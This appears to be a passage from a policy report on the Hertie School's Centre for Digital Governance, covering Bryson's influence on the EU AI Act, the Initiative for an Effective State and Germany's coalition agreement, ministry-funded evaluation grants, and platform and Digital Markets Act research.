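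This fairly describes what the Act requires of the benefits office's vendor, but it fits the rest of the Act less well. An employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions generally breaks the law, however well the developer tested the system. The office must assess how a system will affect people's rights, which is a matter of policy rather than engineering.

Her view also raises the question of why the law is needed. When the Commission argued in 2021 that companies already had to make their systems accurate to sell them, Mueller told Tech Monitor that this "undermines the need for the law in the first place". A Commission spokesperson answered that fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will. That seems right, because an employer who buys a hiring system will notice if it crashes but may never notice that it rejects good applicants, and those applicants are not the vendor's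 customers.

### Too heavy or too weak

Many critics still find the Act too burdensome. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called it a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. Bryson answers this sort of complaint in her chapter, saying that anyone who had seen *Star Trek* could have imagined such a system and that she was certainly thinking about them when she gave advice. But the Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them late in the negotiations. Bryson suspects that big companies encouraged the addition to raise costs for smaller rivals. She approves of the outcome, in which the heaviest of these rules apply only to the largest models.

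Others complain about the high-risk rules, even after the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and the demands on high-risk systems excessive. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to agree the delay quickly and then take their time over deeper reform. Its *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) speaks for makers of machinery and medical devices, among others. These manufacturers have the better case, since they already have to certify their products under other EU laws.

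Critics on the other side think the delay does lasting damage. Soares (2026) points out in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act is not retroactive. If a vendor puts a hiring system on the market before the duties begin, it is exempt unless someone later changes its design significantly. Each extra month therefore exempts more systems, some of them permanently. The 2024 text gave systems for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, so the benefits office could not have avoided the rules forever, but a private employer might. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned that a biased model could cost someone a loan without their knowledge, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

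Enforcement is a weakness of the Act regardless of its timetable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism for enforcing the Act slowly and having too few resources to do so. Bryson had similar worries in 2025, citing the poor enforcement of EU data protection law and doubting that the Commission was searching widely enough for talent.

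Bryson does not seem to have published a response to the Omnibus, though she may have commented on social media. Neither InfoQ's account of her Copenhagen keynote nor the abstract of her September 2026 talk for Max Planck Law mentions the Omnibus. Her earlier work suggests that she would dislike the main argument for the delay, that technical standards were not ready. Haataja and Bryson wrote in 2022 that no company should use missing standards "as an excuse" for neglecting its documentation.

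### Her advisory posts and influence

Bryson's CV of June 2025 lists these posts, among others:

- **Google's external advisory council on advanced technology:** December 2018 to April 2019. Google dissolved it a week after announcing it, following protests about its membership.
- **Global Partnership on AI,** an intergovernmental body: July 2020 to July 2023. She was one of the first nine experts Germany chose, and began co-chairing a subcommittee on AI governance in January 2021.
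- **CEPS task force on AI and cybersecurity,** as a scientific adviser: July 2020 to February 2021, unpaid.
- **Foundation for European Progressive Studies,** reference group on future AI rules: July 2020 to February 2021, unpaid.
- **UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI:** since April 2023.
- **UN disarmament office and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI,** dialogue on responsible innovation in AI for peace and security: since September 2023.

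Her CV also lists many policy consultations. She testified to the European Parliament's consumer protection committee in September 2021, at a hearing on automated decisions. In March 2023 she was one of 20 guests at a lunch in Brussels with Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the Act through Parliament, and the Commission's director for AI. In January 2024 she signed an open letter urging Germany not to block the Act, and she was the only individual signatory the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* named. She also posted on her blog the comments she submitted on the EU expert group's ethics guidelines and the Commission's 2020 white paper.

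The evidence for what happened to that advice comes mostly from Bryson herself. She writes that the chair of the expert group, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked her for a two-page list of points, and that much of it influenced the group's final document. Michael Schönstein, a Hertie School graduate at the German labour ministry, took her papers to the negotiations, and Germany "basically backed" her recommendations. Her influence in Berlin ended after the 2021 election, when the liberal Free Democrats took over digital policy, though the party's parliamentary group still invited her to give a keynote in November 2023, which she called "Don't Fear the Regulator". Her account is plausible, and she says she was only filtering and amplifying many of the ideas, but neither Ala-Pietilä nor Schönstein appears to have confirmed it in public.

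No passage of the Act can be confidently traced to Bryson. In the same 2025 volume, the legal scholar Patricia García Majado traces several of the Act's bans, including those on emotion recognition and some predictive policing, to numbered amendments by Parliament, but nobody has done the same for Bryson's proposals. The definition of AI, on which she campaigned hardest, came from the OECD, and the EU's data protection authorities had already asked for closer links to data protection law.

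The best candidate for a change Bryson influenced is the final Act's use of "deployers" for the organisations that run AI systems. The 2021 draft called them "users", and Haataja and Bryson urged legislators to switch to "deployers" because readers would confuse "users" with ordinary people. Others may have made the same suggestion, and amendments rarely name the outsiders who influenced them.

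## The Centre's projects on the German state and on platform law

Bryson's influence on the AI Act is hard to trace, but Germany's coalition agreement of April 2025 names one of the Centre's projects. In it, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) promised to take up proposals from the Initiative for an Effective State, which had its head office at the Centre. Two research grants worth about €4 million have followed.

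### The idea of an effective state

The German term is *handlungsfähiger Staat*, a state able to act. Four people founded the Initiative in summer 2024: Julia Jäkel, a media executive; Andreas Voßkuhle, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court; and two former federal ministers, Thomas de Maizière and Peer Steinbrück. They wanted to know what has to be in place before any reform, such as one of pensions or taxes, can work. They call these requirements *Gelingensbedingungen*, or conditions for success. They did not try to say how Germany should reform pensions or taxes.

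Parliament can raise housing benefit in a single vote, but local offices have to pay it out, often with their own software. According to the *Zwischenbericht* (interim report, 2025) of the Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat, running all digital services takes more than 400 separate IT set-ups in the counties and more than 10,000 in the municipalities. The initiative's founders want the federal government to supply the software centrally for services with many similar cases, such as housing benefit and car registration.

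They also blame the way Germany makes laws. The time a bill took from first draft to cabinet decision fell from 80 days in the 2017–21 parliament to 44 in the next one, which left little time to check whether the law would work. Legislators also try to be fair to every case, which makes laws hard to read and expensive to carry out. The interim report recommends more flat rates and cut-off dates, and argues that case-by-case treatment is not evidently fairer.

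It offers no evidence for that last claim, which seems doubtful. If the benefits office paid a flat rate for heating instead of checking each bill, it could decide most claims by a fixed rule and might not need a scoring system. But a claimant in a badly insulated home would lose money.

Researchers at the Kopernikus-Projekt Ariadne, a publicly funded project on German energy and climate policy, raised a different objection in *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des deutschen Staates in der Klima- und Energiepolitik* (2025), a briefing that lists Christian Flachsland of the Hertie School as its contact. According to TU Darmstadt's summary, *Prof. Knodt with new Ariadne Briefing* (2025), the main problem is poor coordination between levels of government, whereas the Initiative suggests it is confusion about who does what. The housing benefit example supports Ariadne, since everybody knows which office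 pays but the offices never agreed on a program. The interim report does propose one remedy for poor coordination, majority voting in the council where the federal and state governments settle IT questions.

### Did the recommendations enter the coalition agreement?

The Hertie School states in its annual report that the new government's coalition agreement reflected the Initiative's recommendations, "demonstrating how rigorous scholarship can directly inform policy". The dates are consistent with this. The founders had planned a single report for September 2025, but the previous coalition collapsed and the election was brought forward to 23 February, so they published an interim report with 30 recommendations on 12 March, before the formal coalition talks began. The agreement was public by 9 April, when the news report *So will Schwarz-Rot die Wirtschaft stärken* (2025) quoted from it. The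 final report came out on 14 July, too late to influence the agreement.

The wording is better evidence than the dates. The interim report called for more thorough, integrative and transparent lawmaking ("gründlicher, integrativer, transparenter"). The agreement, which the SPD published as *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025), describes good lawmaking as "gründlich, integrativ und transparent". It also promises that bills will include diagrams of the organisations and procedures involved, as the Initiative had proposed.

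Another match is less likely to be a coincidence. The interim report and the agreement list the same five ways to reduce administrative work, in the same order: flat rates, cut-off dates, permits that count as granted if the authority does not reply in time, a bar on late objections, and exemptions for trivial cases.

The new Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation is a more visible success but weaker evidence of the Initiative's influence. The Initiative had asked for such a ministry and the coalition created one, but German politicians had been calling for a digital ministry for years. Even the four foundations that funded the Initiative (Hertie, Mercator, Fritz Thyssen and ZEIT Bucerius) credit it together with "other actors" in their preface to the final report, Jäkel, de Maizière and colleagues' *Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat* (2025).

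The coalition also left out two proposals. The interim report proposed letting the National Regulatory Control Council, which checks the costs of new laws, halt a bill until the responsible ministry had explained itself. The coalition promised the council a bigger role but no veto. It also dropped the Initiative's proposal to check every bill for its effects on the climate and on social policy. Jäkel and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. The veto was probably the bigger loss, because it would have let an outside body hold up a minister's bill.

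The Initiative clearly influenced the agreement, but "rigorous scholarship" is an exaggeration. The founders consulted about 50 experts in seven working groups and adopted several proposals from other organisations, but they say they wrote every line themselves and take sole responsibility for it. The Centre mostly ran the office. According to the Hertie School's *Background and concept of the initiative*, Hammerschmid was academic director and Martin Klingst, a lawyer and journalist, was managing director.

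The founders' connections probably mattered more than any research. De Maizière is a Christian Democrat and Steinbrück a Social Democrat, so each of the main governing parties heard the proposals from one of its own members. Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier was the Initiative's patron, and Klingst had once led his department for strategic communication and speeches. The coalition's negotiators invited the founders to explain their ideas in person.

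Under the coalition agreement, the regulatory council was to move to the Chancellery, but by July it was in the new digital ministry. On 18 June 2025, the Chancellor and the state premiers agreed, in *Strategisches Zusammenwirken von Bund und Ländern für einen modernen Staat* (2025), to present a joint modernisation agenda by December and to use the Initiative's proposals in it. Stiftung Mercator's *Initiative presents final report on state reform* (2025) prematurely describes the agenda as adopted that day. The federal government sent parliament its own plan, the *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (2025), in October.

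### Two grants to study the reforms

The Initiative ended with its final report, which expanded the list of recommendations to 35. Stiftung Mercator, one of its four funders, is now paying for a study of digital administrative culture that builds on it. Hustedt and Hammerschmid lead the project, which has €1.05 million for 36 months from February 2026. The announcement by the Hertie School (2026) is dated 17 December 2026, evidently a misprint for 2025, since it describes the February start as still to come.

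The two professors want to know why Germany's public sector is still behind after years of spending on digitalisation, and whether anyone can measure a digital culture. They plan to combine surveys, interviews and case studies, set up an advisory board, and run workshops with officials. The mix of methods makes sense. If caseworkers print out every online form, a survey may show that they know how to use the software, but it might take an interview to learn that their manager insists on a paper file. Training would help if the caseworkers lacked skills, but it would not change the manager's rule. The study is in its first year and does not seem to have published results yet.

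The larger grant, about €3 million from the digital ministry, funds the Plattform #Staatsmodernisierung, a three-year project at the Centre. The minister, Karsten Wildberger, presented the grant to Hammerschmid and Klingst on 6 July 2026. According to the Hertie School (2026), its researchers will support the federal and the joint federal-state modernisation agendas and independently evaluate whether the measures work. They will also collect examples of good practice and share them with other reformers. They plan to have the platform running by early 2027, publish first findings within a year and finish in summer 2029.

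The Mercator grant is worth €350,000 a year and the ministry's about €1 million. Together they equal roughly a fifth of the €6.5 million that the whole School raised from outside funders in 2024–25, before either project began. The ministry's grant alone equals about 15%. The School would survive without the ministry's money, but losing it would affect the Centre, which relies on project funding for many of its staff.

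### Can the Centre judge the ministry that pays it?

An evaluator in this position needs to be able to choose what to measure, get the data and publish unfavourable results without asking permission. The choice of measure may matter most. If the ministry counts how many benefits people can apply for online, an office that puts its form on a website scores well, even if a caseworker then retypes every answer. If the evaluator instead measures how many days applicants wait for the money, the same office may show no improvement.

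In its announcement, the School calls the evaluation independent, sets dates for the findings and promises to involve outside researchers, NGOs, states and municipalities, some of whom would probably object if the findings hid failures. Wildberger said the project would show "what is working and where improvements are needed". These statements offer some safeguards, but they are intentions rather than rules. The announcement does not mention a right to publish without the ministry's approval or an outside panel to check the methods, though the grant contract may provide for both. Ariadne, which also has ministry funding, at least states in its briefing that it prepares its publications independently of the ministry.

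A different funder would solve only part of the problem, because Hammerschmid and Klingst ran the office of the Initiative whose proposals the government promised to use, so they will be evaluating ideas they helped to promote. They are also supposed to support the reforms, and it is awkward to report that a measure failed after advising on how to carry it out. The best protection would be to set the criteria before the results come in. The coalition agreement contains some targets that are hard to judge leniently, such as cutting ministry staff by at least 8% by 2029, lowering companies' bureaucracy costs by 25% and letting people found a company within 24 hours.

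The timetable is a further weakness. Germany's next regular federal election is due by March 2029, a few months before the final report, so voters will have only the earlier findings.

### AI in public administration

None of these projects is mainly about AI, but the reforms they cover will affect how German offices use it. The interim report calls a digital state the basis for using AI. The SPD's text of the agreement promises to automate and speed up administrative work, especially with AI, and says the government must do good work with fewer staff. For the benefits office, this could mean a scoring system and fewer people to check its scores. A caseworker who already has too little time to overrule the software would then have even less. The Plattform could usefully study this, although the announcement does not mention AI.

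The Initiative's call for narrower and looser data protection rules is also in some tension with Bryson's complaint that authorities enforce the existing ones poorly. One can consistently want both, but a system that scores benefit claims becomes more powerful with every register it can search, so applicants have more to lose if the rules are loosened first and enforcement never improves.

The recent work that the Hertie School highlights from its two public-management professors is not about AI. The School's list for 2024–25 includes a systematic review by Breaugh, Hammerschmid and Stockreiter of research on public values in public-private partnerships for digitalisation. The review is still relevant to AI, since government offices often buy it from companies. Hustedt's article compares senior civil servants' roles in dealing with the media.

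The annual report describes one study of AI for public tasks, by Lynn Kaack, the School's Assistant Professor of Computer Science and Public Policy, who is not among the Centre's four main professors. The doctoral researcher Josefine Hintz led the team, which mapped 2,300 peer-reviewed articles from 1994 to 2024 on machine learning and climate policy in cities. They found plenty of research on traffic management and consumer behaviour, which have relatively small effects on emissions, and much less on redesigning street networks or changing the fuels that heat buildings. Kaack suggests that researchers may be following the available data or commercial interests. The study covers published research rather than what city governments do, and Kaack says it is not yet well understood how to put the research into practice.

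### Stockmann and the design of platforms

The Initiative's final report also covered platform law, the Centre's other main subject, and proposed ending social media companies' exemption from liability for the content they distribute. The Digital Services Act (DSA) keeps that exemption for platforms that do not know about illegal content or that act quickly once they do. Germany could not abolish the exemption alone, and platforms liable for every post would probably delete many legal ones to be safe.

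Stockmann took a different approach at the Centre's launch in 2020, when the DSA was still a plan. According to the Hertie School, she called for rules that tackle the causes of harmful content and traced those causes to the companies' advertising business. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. Its recommender system, the AI that picks what each user sees next, may therefore favour posts that make people angry, even when those posts are legal.

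Her research on China gives some support to the idea that design matters. In *Designing authoritarian deliberation* (2020), Stockmann, Luo and Shen combined interviews with a nationwide survey and an online experiment. They found that Weibo, where posts are public as on Twitter, encouraged political talk more than WeChat, which is built around private contacts. Design made less difference when the topic was politically sensitive. The study compared whole platforms under censorship, so it cannot show how a particular recommender system affects users in Europe. Researchers need data from the companies to study that.

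### Digital Governance for Democratic Renewal

Access to that data has become the main theme of the Centre's project with Columbia World Projects, a programme at Columbia University. The project, Digital Governance for Democratic Renewal, began in September 2023, and the Knight Foundation helps fund it. According to Columbia World Projects' *Overview and Background*, more than 80 researchers, regulators, journalists and others had met by May 2024 to discuss how to implement the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and what the United States could borrow from them.

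One of their topics was "middleware", third-party software that sits between a platform and its users. A user who disliked a platform's recommender system could, for example, have a newspaper or a charity rank the posts instead. This would weaken the platform's control over what people read without giving that control to the government. The difficulty is privacy, because the middleware company might see posts by the user's friends, who never agreed to that.

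From November 2024 to May 2025, a working group looked at who would pay for research on platforms. According to the Hertie School's *Digital Governance for Democratic Renewal*, it was meant to recommend flexible ways of funding academics, journalists and civil society groups. This funding is important because researchers need more than access to data. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video app shows teenagers more diet videos the longer they watch. She needs records of what the app showed to whom, which she can't get from public posts. The DSA may entitle her to the data, but she still needs money for a secure server and for someone who can handle billions of records.

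The resulting report, *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis and Accountability*, came out in October 2025 and drew on more than 120 experts. Columbia Global's *Why Access to Data Is Key to Democratic Resilience* (2025) lists the report's main recommendations: standard procedures for giving vetted researchers safe access, cooperation across borders, and investment in the skills and infrastructure of emerging democracies. These are sensible but unsurprising, and they fill a gap in Bryson's process audits, which may not show how a system affects people once it is in use.

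The project held its first conference in New York that month. Columbia World Projects' *Can we redesign the digital world to serve democracy* announced six online discussions for that autumn and winter. A new working group started in spring 2026 and was due to run until October. Its members are studying which competition tools still work while Europe and the United States disagree on digital policy, and how much discretion regulators should have. The group does not seem to have published its conclusions yet.

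### Enforcing the Digital Markets Act

The Centre's other platform project is about enforcement. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, leads it, and the Centre is one of several university partners. They called for papers in June 2023 and held a first symposium that November, with money from the Adessium Foundation and Open Society Foundations (ARTICLE 19, 2023). Shortly before the symposium, Tech Policy Press's *Time to Enforce* argued for "participatory enforcement", in which the Commission would work with experts, civil society, businesses, users and the gatekeepers themselves.

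The first year of enforcement made the gatekeepers' part in this look less attractive. Less than a month after the companies had to comply, the Commission opened investigations into Apple, Google and Meta. ARTICLE 19's *Digital Markets Act*, which reports on the second symposium, concludes that the Commission's few resources have forced it to be pragmatic, leaving people unsure whether the law can work. It recommends that the Commission be ready to go beyond dialogue and enforce the rules assertively. This seems right, since a gatekeeper can keep talking for years while its smaller competitors go out of business.

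The third symposium took place in Brussels on 20 and 21 November 2025. *What Europe's Digital Markets Act Has Delivered So Far and What Comes Next* (Dempsey and Stasi, 2025) opened a series of articles based on it. Another article in the series, which appears in Tech Policy Press' *Symposium on Digital Markets Act (DMA) Enforcement*, is about whether the law can free users' data "in the AI Age". This matters for competition between AI assistants. If a gatekeeper's assistant can draw on ten years of a user's emails and searches, a rival can hardly match it unless the user can transfer that history to the rival.
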